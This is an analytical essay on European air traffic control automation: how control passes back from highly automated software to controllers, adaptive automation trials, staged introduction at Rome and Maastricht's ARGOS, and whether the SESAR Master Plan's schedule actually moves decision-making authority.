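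Acceptance deserves as much scrutiny as refusal. Some of the Swedish controllers in the follow-up to MUFASA accepted solutions they disagreed with, and controllers at Shannon accepted more solutions when they were busy. If a provider treats every refusal as a problem to explain and every acceptance as proof that the tool is ready, it will tend to raise the level of automation whatever the controllers do.

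## Returning control to the controller

Controllers who agree to work with highly automated tools will sometimes have to take work back from them mid-shift. A level 4 system, for example, might run a sector all morning without help, then reach its limits when crews ask to fly around afternoon thunderstorms. The system then alerts a controller, who takes over the traffic it has been directing.

### Who changes the level of automation

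Automation is adaptable if the human changes the division of work, and adaptive if the system does, for example because traffic is building up. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) uses "hybrid" for an arrangement in which either the human or the system may change the division of work within set limits.

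Master Plan level 3 is adaptable, because the supervising controller chooses which aircraft to give to the software. Level 4 is hybrid, because either the controller or the software can end it. The software "suggests" a lower level, but the controller can hardly refuse if the software cannot work safely outside its scope, so in practice the software determines when level 4 ends.

Adaptable automation requires controllers to realise that they need help and find time to delegate, which is hardest when they are busiest. Adaptive automation can give controllers tasks or take them away when they aren't expecting it.

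### The four premises of level 4

Returning from level 4 to a lower level is safe only if four things are true:

1. The software recognises that it is about to leave its predefined scope.
2. It does so early enough for a person to act.
3. The controller can rebuild a picture of the traffic in that time.
4. The traffic is light enough for a person to handle.

If each premise held in 99% of cases, independently of the others, about one return of control in 25 would go wrong. The premises are unlikely to be independent, because a storm that takes the software outside its scope also makes the traffic harder to understand and handle.

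Software can detect the limits of its scope most easily when it measures them directly, as with the number of aircraft in the sector. It is much harder for software to detect that its own data or predictions are wrong. MINIMA, a SESAR project on the effects of monitoring highly automated systems, assumed that such errors would occur. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, its researchers kept a human in the system because nobody could guarantee that software would detect and resolve every conflict, or that every aircraft would follow its planned path precisely enough.

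In a simulation reported in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professional controllers a set of tools that included an automatic conflict solver, removed the tools after eight minutes, and returned them eight minutes later with faults. The solver now marked some aircraft as managed without resolving their conflict. Software with this fault would not alert the controller to step in, and a controller who believed the mark would have no reason to check.

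The researchers planned these faults, so the trial does not show how often real software would make such mistakes. It also provides no direct evidence that software can reliably recognise the limits of its scope. A provider would need to test that separately, using situations the designers had not seen.

### Two minutes or eight

Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 480 knots each are closing at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. If they must stay 5 nautical miles apart, a warning two minutes before they breach this minimum comes when they are 37 nautical miles apart, and an eight-minute warning comes when they are 133 apart.

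The controller cannot spend all of this time thinking. One solution is to climb one aircraft by 1,000 feet. For illustration, say that the clearance and readback take 20 seconds, the crew needs another 10 seconds to begin the climb, and the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet a minute. The solution then takes 70 seconds to carry out:

| | Two-minute warning | Eight-minute warning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the aircraft at the warning | 37 nautical miles | 133 nautical miles |
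| Time needed to carry out the solution | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Time left to understand the traffic and decide | 50 seconds | 410 seconds |

Measurements from related tasks give a rough idea of how much a controller could do in 50 seconds. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students worked a simplified air traffic simulation. For half of them, software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, the software missed six of the 30 conflicts without warning.

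The students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. The aircraft in the example would close by more than 3 nautical miles in that time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

Studies of automated cars have found that drivers take 3 to 20 seconds to respond to a request to take over, according to the UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*. A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but a controller also has to find out what each aircraft has been cleared to do and predict a dozen flight paths in three dimensions.

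Looking once at each of 12 aircraft, for two seconds each, would take the controller 24 seconds. If working controllers were delayed as long as the students were, that would add 12 seconds. Checking that a new path is free of conflicts might take another 10, the figure that *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) gives for checking a direct route. The controller would then have used 46 of the 50 seconds on a single conflict. With eight minutes' warning, they would still have about six minutes left.

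This sum is rough, because none of the figures measures a working controller taking over from level 4. The software could save time by identifying the two aircraft, but the controller would still have to check that the climb did not create a conflict with a third. The comparison still suggests that a two-minute warning is too short for a general return of control, even if it is enough for a controller who has been following the traffic.

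To give the controller a longer warning, the software has to predict further ahead, so it will sometimes return control for a problem that never develops. Some events can't be predicted at all. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure, for example, its crew will descend immediately and the controller will have no warning.

### Rebuilding the picture

A National Research Council panel listed monitoring for rare, unexpected events and projecting complicated flight paths among the things controllers do poorly. It considered controllers very effective at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view. This suggests that when software returns control, it should display which clearances it has given, what it was about to do, and why it stopped, as well as sounding an alarm.

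Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tested whether questions could keep people ready to take over from automation. Eight staff members and students at TU Delft supervised fully automated traffic while answering a yes-or-no question about every 100 seconds. Some questions were about simple facts, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type, while others required looking ahead, such as judging when a conflict would become critical. An alarm then signalled that the automation had failed, and the participants took control of about 12 aircraft.

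Participants' workload rose sharply after the alarm, but all aircraft kept the minimum separation. The rise was smaller after the more demanding questions, especially when participants had been supervising for 29 minutes rather than seven. The questions did not clearly improve how well participants controlled the traffic. Every run included questions, so the experiment shows that one kind was better than the other, but not that asking questions is better than asking none.

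The takeover was easier than a real one in some ways. All the aircraft flew at the same level, the participants knew that a failure might come, and the researchers sounded the alarm at exactly the right moment. But the simulation ran at twice normal speed and the participants were not controllers, which made it harder. The result is mildly encouraging for announced failures in moderate traffic.

Experiencing a failure may help less than expected. Groups with more automation still had poorer awareness after one failure and were slower to notice the next, according to a researcher quoted by General Aviation News (2009), who had expected the first failure to make people more cautious. Providers should therefore be wary of relying on one simulated failure a year to keep controllers alert.

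The trial by Borghini and colleagues came closer to real conditions, with professional controllers, more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. It did not measure how long the controllers took to regain their picture of the traffic. Its purpose was to model how mental states such as stress and attention interact. The performance score combined an expert's rating, the controller's own rating and how quickly the controller answered a pop-up question. Because the formula divided the expert's rating by the controller's, a self-critical controller scored higher than a confident one for the same work.

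### More traffic than a person can handle

*State of the Art report* (Berberian, 2016), a review for MINIMA, describes automation as a way to meet growing demand for flights. If a provider uses level 4 to put more aircraft in a sector than a controller could separate unaided, even an alert and skilled controller cannot safely take back control of them all.

Imagine a sector where a controller can handle 12 aircraft and the software can handle 20, each of which spends 15 minutes there. On taking over, the controller would have 190 pairs of aircraft to consider instead of 66. Neighbouring sectors could help by sending no more traffic. With aircraft evenly spaced, one would then leave every 45 seconds:

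| Time since the flow stopped | Aircraft left in the sector |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 20 |
| 2 minutes | About 17 |
| 6 minutes | 12 |
| 8 minutes | About 9 |

An eight-minute warning, unlike a two-minute one, could therefore make the traffic manageable by the time the controller takes over. Even that estimate is optimistic, since controllers in neighbouring sectors cannot stop aircraft that are about to cross the border. If a storm affects several sectors, their controllers may all be trying to hold traffic back at once.

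The provider could instead split the sector and bring in more controllers, but keeping them on standby would use up some of the savings from automation. Or the software could keep the aircraft that are still within its scope and return only the others to the controller. This would help if the two groups were far apart. Near a storm, though, an aircraft that the controller turns may cross the path of one the software is directing.

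People also seem to recover less well when they are busy. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. In re-creations of real separation errors, carried out for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, controllers' ability to report details of the traffic was related to how many aircraft they were handling. Under high workload, they appeared to pay less attention to some aircraft to keep track of more important information.

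The US National Academies advised planners to preserve the system's ability to recover from failures, since they can never assume perfect reliability. Eurocontrol's model policy for STCA similarly leaves the tool out when calculating how much traffic a sector can take. If providers treated level 4 in the same way, controllers could still handle the traffic after a return to manual control. But automation could then make their work easier without letting them handle more aircraft, and much of the economic case for it would disappear.

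In its automation roadmap, the SESAR Joint Undertaking sets neither a minimum warning time nor a limit on traffic at level 4. It does promise that the system's demands on people will be "commensurate with human capabilities and limitations", and that designers will look for early signs that a system is deteriorating. Read strictly, the first promise would rule out traffic that a controller could not take back from the system.

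The SESAR Joint Undertaking's roadmap, however, also expects controllers to cover wider areas, with their competence linked to operating the system instead of to particular sectors. They would know less about the local traffic and would probably need longer to rebuild their picture of it. The roadmap therefore needs a rule that links the amount of traffic permitted to the warning time and the number of controllers available. Without one, a provider could meet the definition of level 4 and still have no safe way to return control to its controllers.

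### MINIMA's changing tasks

The MINIMA researchers tried to keep controllers involved before anything went wrong. Berberian had identified declining vigilance as one of the main reasons people perform poorly after long periods of monitoring, so the researchers built an adaptive system that gives tasks back to controllers when their attention drops.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested adaptive automation with 14 controllers from the Italian provider ENAV. The controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute runs. In one run, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, software estimated their vigilance from electrical brain activity and could change the level every five minutes. When vigilance was low, the controllers had to accept aircraft and give clearances by hand.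 They also received questions about the traffic, and the software highlighted aircraft they had not looked at.

| | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in vigilance from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Share of time with low vigilance | 60% | 39% |

The controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with the adaptive system, which supports the vigilance results. The system made no significant difference to their questionnaire answers on workload and mind-wandering.

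The vigilance score is open to doubt because the researchers calibrated it by assuming that each controller was alert in the first five minutes of a 15-minute session and inattentive in the last five. The score may therefore have picked up anything that changes over that time. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare their system with one that changed level at random. Occasional tasks at fixed times, which require no electrodes, might have kept controllers just as alert.

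In the MINIMA trial, controllers never had to take over from failed automation. The trial shows that giving controllers tasks can keep them more attentive, but not that they would recover faster or keep aircraft apart more reliably. MINIMA's approach also depends on traffic that a controller can handle manually. In a sector with more traffic than a person can handle, the software could not safely return the tasks meant to keep the controller alert.

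*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment that used brain signals for the opposite purpose, to switch automation on when any of 12 student controllers became overloaded. The system reduced their workload. By contrast, a level 4 system that reaches the limit of its scope withdraws help just as the traffic becomes difficult.

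### The Swedish designs

Swedish researchers have proposed an approach they call the reduced autonomy workspace, in which software consults the controller about a specific decision before it has to hand over the whole task. In their example, the best way to separate two aircraft would take one of them too close to the next sector. The software cannot negotiate an exception, so it asks the controller whether to seek one from that sector. If the controller does not answer in time, the software uses a longer route that is also safe.

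The question should concern the choice the controller has to make, so that they do not have to reconstruct the whole conflict. The software monitors how busy the controller is and waits for a convenient moment to ask, but always leaves a fixed minimum time for an answer. If no convenient moment comes, it takes the safe alternative without asking.

This avoids much of the time pressure in the head-on example because nothing dangerous happens if the controller stays silent. For the same reason, it cannot solve the hardest cases. The researchers intended it only for non-critical situations and left emergencies to alarms and backup procedures. They illustrated the idea with a scripted simulation, which did not test how controllers would respond.

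Lundberg and colleagues later used a version of it in a digital assistant for en-route control. Two controllers tried the assistant in a simulator, and others watched and joined a workshop. In one scenario, the assistant coordinated a route near the sector border, which the participants considered workable. In another, it offered to take charge of one aircraft and resolve its conflicts with three others, which they considered problematic.

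The controllers' main objection was that the conflict could not be separated from the rest of the traffic. Any other crew might ask for a new route, and the controllers did not know how the assistant would react. They also worried about losing skill if the assistant handled most situations and returned only the difficult ones. The test involved very few people, but the objection is strong because it applies to any system that returns some aircraft and keeps others.

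The participants then designed a task they preferred. A flight from Norway to Poland might have to wait up to 30 minutes before it could turn onto a direct route that avoided restricted airspace. The assistant would watch for the chance to turn and tell the controller, who would check for conflicts before approving it. The participants trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts. If the assistant failed, the controller would only have to resume watching for a shortcut.

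### CODA's predictions

The AI assistant from CODA, the SESAR project that delegates only support tasks, works in three modes. In Manual, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes over the task by itself, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto.

To choose a mode, the assistant rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low, medium or high, both at present and as predicted for the near future. It converts the ratings to 1, 2 and 3 and calculates a weighted average of the present and predicted values for each factor. The highest of the three averages determines whether the assistant should do more.

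For example, if traffic is medium now and likely to become high, equal weights give a score of 2.5. With a threshold of 2.25 for Proactive-Light, the assistant would offer help before the busy period began. It would return to Manual only after the score had stayed below a lower threshold for some time, so small changes in traffic would not make it switch back and forth.

The assistant never takes responsibility for separation. Veyrié and colleagues would let it suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart, and it may not take over tasks for a flight in a suspected conflict. The controller can reclaim any task. These limits make returning control much safer than at level 4, because the controller has been separating the traffic throughout.

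The assistant may enter Proactive-Strong only with a sufficiently reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. If that estimate becomes unreliable, for example because an electrode comes loose, the transition rules move the assistant down to Proactive-Light and can then move it to Manual. This could return tasks to the controller during a traffic peak. It would be safer to stop the assistant taking on new tasks but let it finish those it already has.

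Predicting who needs help is also difficult. Griffiths and colleagues found in one experiment that trust and fatigue predicted how quickly people took over, but they could not reproduce those results in a very similar later one. This is a reason to test CODA's predictions on new controllers before using those predictions to change anyone's work. It does not refute CODA's approach, because Griffiths and colleagues used a questionnaire and CODA relies on body signals.

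Expert controllers helped set CODA's limits in workshops, and four controllers tried the assistant in Madrid in 2025. Veyrié and colleagues treat lower workload as a design aim and do not claim to have shown that a sector can handle more traffic. Even a successful trial of CODA would provide little evidence about returning control from level 4, because controllers using it never give up the task that would be hardest to take back.

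## Introducing automation by stages

Returning control during a shift takes minutes. It takes months or decades for a centre to stop expecting its controllers to make a certain kind of decision at all. Planners can divide this longer transfer into stages in several ways:

| Staged by | Where the change starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Quiet hours | Rome's new system, which controllers used at night first |
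| Traffic | Flights that are easy to handle | Maastricht's plan to automate "basic" flights |
| Task | One function, for every flight | Software that sends frequency changes |
| Site | One centre or sector | A system that only Maastricht is developing |
| Calendar date | Everywhere, by a certain year | The Master Plan's target of level 2 by 2035 |

The first four limit the damage an unproven system can do. For example, a failure at night affects few aircraft, and a failure at one centre leaves the others working. A date gives no such protection, because it sets when providers change without giving them a way to find out whether the change is safe.

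### The changeover at Rome

SHAPE's advice on introducing new systems came more from practice than from experiments. In late 2000, Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol visited the new control centre at Rome and two centres under development at Malmö and Stockholm. Kelly combined Kirwan's notes with lessons from simulations and earlier research.

At Rome, a fifth of the controllers took part in developing the system. Kelly expected this to improve the design and to give those controllers a sense of ownership, which they would pass on to their colleagues. But projects tend to use whichever controllers are available, and if these all work en route, approach controllers may distrust a system they will also have to use. The Swedish aviation authority originally drew its group from every kind of air traffic service, including small towers.

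Training and transition at Rome lasted eight months, from October to May, which also gave the developers more time to find faults. Kelly recommends that controllers do the teaching, because engineers know the system better but don't know how best to use it with real traffic. The training should include system failures, because new systems often fail much more in their early months, even after extensive testing.

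Rome's controllers first used the system in night sessions from 11pm to 4am, and later from 8pm to 4am. The centre kept some of the old system as a fallback for serious problems but never used it, and was removing it by the time Kelly wrote. Kelly accepts that other centres might prefer to have no fallback, so that controllers have to make the new system work.

Rome's experience is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for introducing automation by stages. Kelly gives no figures for errors or delays during the transition, and does not compare Rome with a centre that changed over quickly. Careful staging, a good system or luck could each explain why the Rome centre never needed its backup.

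These centres also moved controllers to new tools while leaving the decisions to the controllers. Eurocontrol still replaces tools in this way. For example, it plans to gradually replace two older interfaces with a new one for managing traffic flows.

Moving decisions to software would make it much harder to keep a fallback. If the new system at Rome had failed, controllers could have gone back to equipment they had used a few months earlier, and they would have been in practice because they had never stopped making the decisions themselves. After ten years at Master Plan level 4, the fallback would be a controller who had rarely made those decisions.

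### Before capacity runs out

Kelly advises providers to introduce a new system before traffic reaches the centre's capacity. Otherwise, controllers have no time to learn the system and are tempted to return to their old routines. Kelly admits that this is difficult, since providers usually want a new system because they need more capacity, and deliveries are often late.

How long providers have to introduce automation depends on the traffic forecast. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects traffic to grow by around 5% a year until 2030. De Rooij's doctoral thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), cites a Eurocontrol forecast that flights will rise from 10.1 million in 2023 to 12.2 million in 2030, or about 2.7% a year. A sector with room for 20% more traffic would be full in less than four years at 5% growth and in about seven years at 2.7%.

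In many parts of Europe, traffic in 2024 had passed the level of 2019, the previous record year, so some centres may be too late to follow Kelly's advice.

### Shadow mode and night sessions

In shadow mode, a new system runs on live traffic data while the old one remains in control. Controllers can see how the new tools perform with real flights, including emergencies, without putting anyone at risk. Kelly considers this highly desirable because controllers in a simulation always know that it isn't real. The trial should use an early version of the real system, since versions built for simulation typically leave out exceptional situations.

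Shadow mode suits a tool that only gives information. If MTCD predicts a conflict and the controller does nothing about it, observers can see whether the aircraft really came close. Shadow mode is less suitable for software that makes decisions. If the software would have climbed an aircraft to flight level 380 but the controller turned it instead, nobody learns whether the crew would have accepted the climb or what the software would have done next.

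After a few such differences, the traffic reflects the controller's decisions rather than the software's. Shadow mode can therefore test many single decisions but not an hour of consecutive ones. A simulation can test the whole hour, but without real crews or real weather. A provider that had done both would still learn something new when the software first controlled real aircraft.

Kelly places night sessions between shadow mode and full operation. At Rome, these sessions gave controllers confidence that the system worked, at least in light traffic. But people learn less efficiently at night, and light traffic rarely produces the complicated conflicts in which a new tool might fail. Starting the sessions at 8pm instead of 11pm presumably added busier traffic as well as three more hours, so the earlier start was a useful intermediate step.

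### The Master Plan's dates

Under the Joint Undertaking's schedule, European air traffic control will be at level 0 in 2030, level 2 by 2035, and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045. According to de Rooij, Europe is now at level 0 and moving towards level 1.

The schedule thus leaves controllers' authority much as it is until 2030 and then changes it quickly. Within five years, controllers would go from making every decision unaided to approving the software's solutions. Ten years later, in some phases of flight, they would no longer approve those solutions.

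In the 2020 edition, the Joint Undertaking aimed to complete the modernised system, which it calls the Digital European Sky, by 2040; in the 2025 edition, it moved the date to 2045. The highest level planned for controllers looks unchanged because, as de Rooij points out, the old level 5 was meant only for drone traffic. But level 4 has changed from "high automation" for all tasks to "confined automation" within a predefined scope. De Rooij thinks the new name acknowledges that a high level may suit a limited scope better than every situation.

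Software that ran only quiet sectors at night could meet the new definition of level 4 but not the old one. The target is therefore easier to reach, as well as five years later. This may well be a sensible correction, but someone who compared only the numbers in the two editions would see the delay and not notice that the target had been lowered.

Earlier forecasts are a reason to treat these dates cautiously. De Rooij quotes a claim from 1987 that the FAA's new computers would lead to highly automated air traffic control by the turn of the century. The idea of flight-centric control, in which a controller follows particular flights instead of managing a sector, dates from 2001, but no provider was using it by 2025.

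### ARGOS at Maastricht

Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre has a detailed plan for moving decisions to software. The centre's system, ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System), began as an idea for handling traffic between 1 and 3 a.m., according to Eurocontrol's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019).

A study at the centre in 2017 had questioned whether automating one task after another would ever lead to full automation. The strategy criticises this approach because it passes through a stage in which software makes most of the decisions and people monitor it. Maastricht instead chose to automate simple flights completely and then gradually widen the range of automated flights. Controllers would keep the complex flights and have better tools, so they would still control aircraft for much of their shift.

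The prototype follows fairly simple rules. It tries to send each aircraft directly to its exit point, let it climb as early and descend as late as possible, and keep it inside the centre's airspace. It must also keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, plus a margin that grows the further ahead it plans. In 2019, the required separation was 6.5 miles when planning eight minutes ahead. By 2023 it was 8 miles, according to Hendrickx in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*. A wider margin makes room for larger prediction errors but rules out more solutions, so the software would probably leave more conflicts to controllers.

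Hendrickx, who heads the centre's technical development, says ARGOS would use data link to send changes of level and route, new transponder codes and new radio frequencies. The ground system would then check each instruction against data from the aircraft. After a climb clearance, for example, it would check the altitude the crew had selected.

To check a change of route, ARGOS would need the aircraft's own prediction of its path, which few aircraft transmit. De Rooij reports that about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights (about 2%) had the necessary connection in 2024, and that the centre expected 800 (about 15%) in 2026. The equipment on board may therefore limit which flights ARGOS can fully handle, even when traffic is simple.

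The centre plans three modes:

| Mode | What ARGOS does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and carries out approved plans by data link | Approves, rejects or asks for a new plan, and instructs flights without a data link |
| 2 | Plans and controls the flights that an algorithm allocates to it | Controls all other flights and can take back any of ARGOS's |
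| 3 | Plans and controls every flight, and raises an alert for those it cannot handle well | Monitors or takes over when alerted |

Mode 1 is close to automation level 2 in the Master Plan. In mode 2, some flights would be at automation level 3 or 4 while the controller handled others in the same sector at a much lower level.

Maastricht intends to introduce mode 1 gradually, to validate the system and win controllers' trust before using the other modes. This is sensible, but trust won in mode 1 may not carry over to mode 2. The centre could get firmer evidence by recording which plans controllers rejected and working out how many would have been unsafe.

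### Deciding which flights are simple

Starting automation with basic flights requires a way to recognise them. About 80% of Maastricht's traffic is climbing or descending, so if only level flights counted as basic, ARGOS would handle at most a fifth of the traffic. The centre therefore began training a machine-learning model to identify basic flights.

De Rooij asked Maastricht controllers to rate how complex a single flight was within a real traffic picture. Despite individual differences, the ratings reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights. Complexity depended mostly on possible interactions with other aircraft. An algorithm could therefore allocate flights at the two extremes without adapting to each controller, but designers would still have to decide where to divide the flights in between. A flight can also stop being simple if a storm or another crew's request changes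 the traffic around it.

In an earlier simulation, six controllers could give any of 104 flights to the software and take them back whenever they liked. They mostly ignored its suggestions about which flights to delegate. They often took a flight back just to give it a shortcut, which the software could not do. Most also rejected giving one sector to software and the next to a controller, and preferred to divide flights according to how the flights interacted. This preference is evidence against introducing automation site by site if the sites are neighbouring sectors.

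When the software and the controller divide the traffic within a sector, an aircraft under the software's control can conflict with one under the controller's. In the simulations, the controller had to resolve every such conflict. In the last and most realistic simulation, some of these conflicts arose because the software did not account for the standing agreements with neighbouring centres, which the controllers followed. At one point an aircraft failed to carry out a climb the software had instructed. Most controllers were surprised and could not immediately tell whether the software, the pilot or the simulator was at fault.

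These experiments left out bad weather, unexpected requests from pilots and deliberate failures of the automation, so they probably understate how often the two groups of flights would interfere with each other. De Rooij also recommends always leaving controllers a minimum number of flights, even if some are simple, to prevent boredom and loss of skill. A centre that followed this advice would stop expanding automation well before the software handled every flight.

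Night traffic would reduce some of these problems. Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives it as an example of when the system might carry out solutions by itself. If the software failed, the controller would have fewer aircraft to take back, but would probably be less alert at two in the morning than in the daytime, especially after hours of handling almost nothing. A year of uneventful nights would also be weak evidence of how the system would perform on a summer afternoon with thunderstorms.

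### What controllers use today

Parts of the ARGOS work are in service. Since 2020, the menus Maastricht's controllers use to enter clearances have marked occupied flight levels with colours. In 2024, the centre added a display that shows which combinations of level and heading will be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. The controller still chooses and issues the clearance.

This display fits the Master Plan's definition of level 1 because it shows the controller the range of workable solutions. For this function, Maastricht is therefore ahead of a schedule that puts Europe at level 0 in 2030.

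No public report had described ARGOS itself clearing live traffic by late 2026. In May 2026, Eurocontrol (2026) was still seeking a programmer for the ARGOS interface. According to Eurocontrol, the Maastricht centre's director spoke of a drive to "explore" new technologies, including automation, when presenting the centre's 2025 results. The 2019 strategy sketches operations on 12 December 2028, with basic and complex traffic handled separately, which would leave Maastricht about two years to make that change.

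Legal questions may delay it further. In 2019, the centre still had to assess how international rules, liability, oversight and certification would apply to the most automated version. By 2023, Hendrickx intended to use the existing certification process. Hendrickx also expected responsibility to shift from individual operators to organisations and manufacturers, and liability to depend on whether the product was defective rather than whether someone was negligent. This would partly meet IFATCA's demand that responsibility follow authority.

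Maastricht has also tried automation for a narrower purpose, helping aircraft avoid air in which they leave lasting condensation trails, which can warm the climate. The centre ran an operational trial with the German research organisation DLR in 2021 and a simulation with 21 controllers in 2023, according to MUAC (2024). A 2024 trial provided automated support for the clearances themselves, which still leaves the decision with the controller. This approach introduces automation by task, and the choice of task is cautious because a failed attempt to avoid a trail need not bring aircraft closer together.

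Other European centres have not reported going further, so the live evidence from Europe so far concerns tools that inform and advise. NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026) describes a Eurocontrol working group in which service providers from across Europe discuss how to develop and introduce new tools safely. Dubois, in *Europe's Air Traffic Management Planners Gear Up For Automation*, expects that control centres may become more automated "in the coming decades".

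### Whether the schedule moves authority

A published schedule could transfer authority in a controlled way if moving to each level required good results at the one before. In the Master Plan, the Joint Undertaking lists conditions for success, including suitable regulation, support for early movers, coordinated deployment, concentrated research and workforce involvement. These would all help, but none is a measured result, such as how often level 2 software proposes an unsafe climb or how well controllers recover when it fails.

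The list also doesn't cover withdrawing a level of automation once it is in use. A level 4 system can return control to controllers during a shift, but for a provider to withdraw level 4 after a bad year, someone would have to decide beforehand which results were bad enough and who could order the withdrawal. The withdrawal would also have to happen while enough controllers could still do the work without it.

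The dates also do not bind providers to give software more authority. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expresses its targets as future system capabilities, so a provider could buy a system capable of level 4, run it at level 1, and still claim to have the capability. The EU does set binding deadlines for equipment that automation needs, but this equipment does not require controllers to give up any decisions. Nearly all flights above flight level 285 have had to carry a data link since 2020, and de Rooij expects newly built aircraft to have to transmit their predicted paths from 2028.

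A provider must show that each change is safe whatever the date, so it can miss the 2035 target if it isn't ready, and it need not wait until then if it is ready sooner.

The schedule can still influence authority indirectly. The Joint Undertaking estimates that investors will get back €7 for every euro by 2040 and €17 by 2050. Providers that buy data links and software because of such estimates, and then let traffic grow, will find it expensive to stop at level 2. They may be tempted to interpret unclear safety evidence favourably.

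### Why the programme is late

In 2017, the European Court of Auditors found that SESAR had fallen behind its original schedule and become significantly more expensive. In 2019, it concluded that EU rules for coordinated deployment had added value but that much of the accompanying funding had been unnecessary.

The Joint Undertaking acknowledges in the current Master Plan that the development and deployment of new systems is not keeping up with traffic. It points out that SESAR has produced over 130 solutions, many already in use, and hopes its deployment objectives will speed up progress. The number of solutions shows that the research has been productive, but not how many of them changed what controllers decide.

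Baumgartner, Andribet and Garot (2026), in *Fixing Europe's air traffic system*, say the reforms stalled because countries resisted giving up national control. The Covid-19 crisis then left a shortfall of €8.6 billion, and many governments had to rescue their service providers. The three are a Skyguide controller and two former Eurocontrol managers, so they know the system well but are not independent of it.

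These causes are political and financial. As far as these accounts show, nobody postponed the Master Plan's targets because software had failed a safety test or controllers had recovered badly from a failure, so the delays are not evidence of caution. If governments agreed on reform and found the money, deployment could speed up without any better evidence that controllers can safely hand over their decisions.
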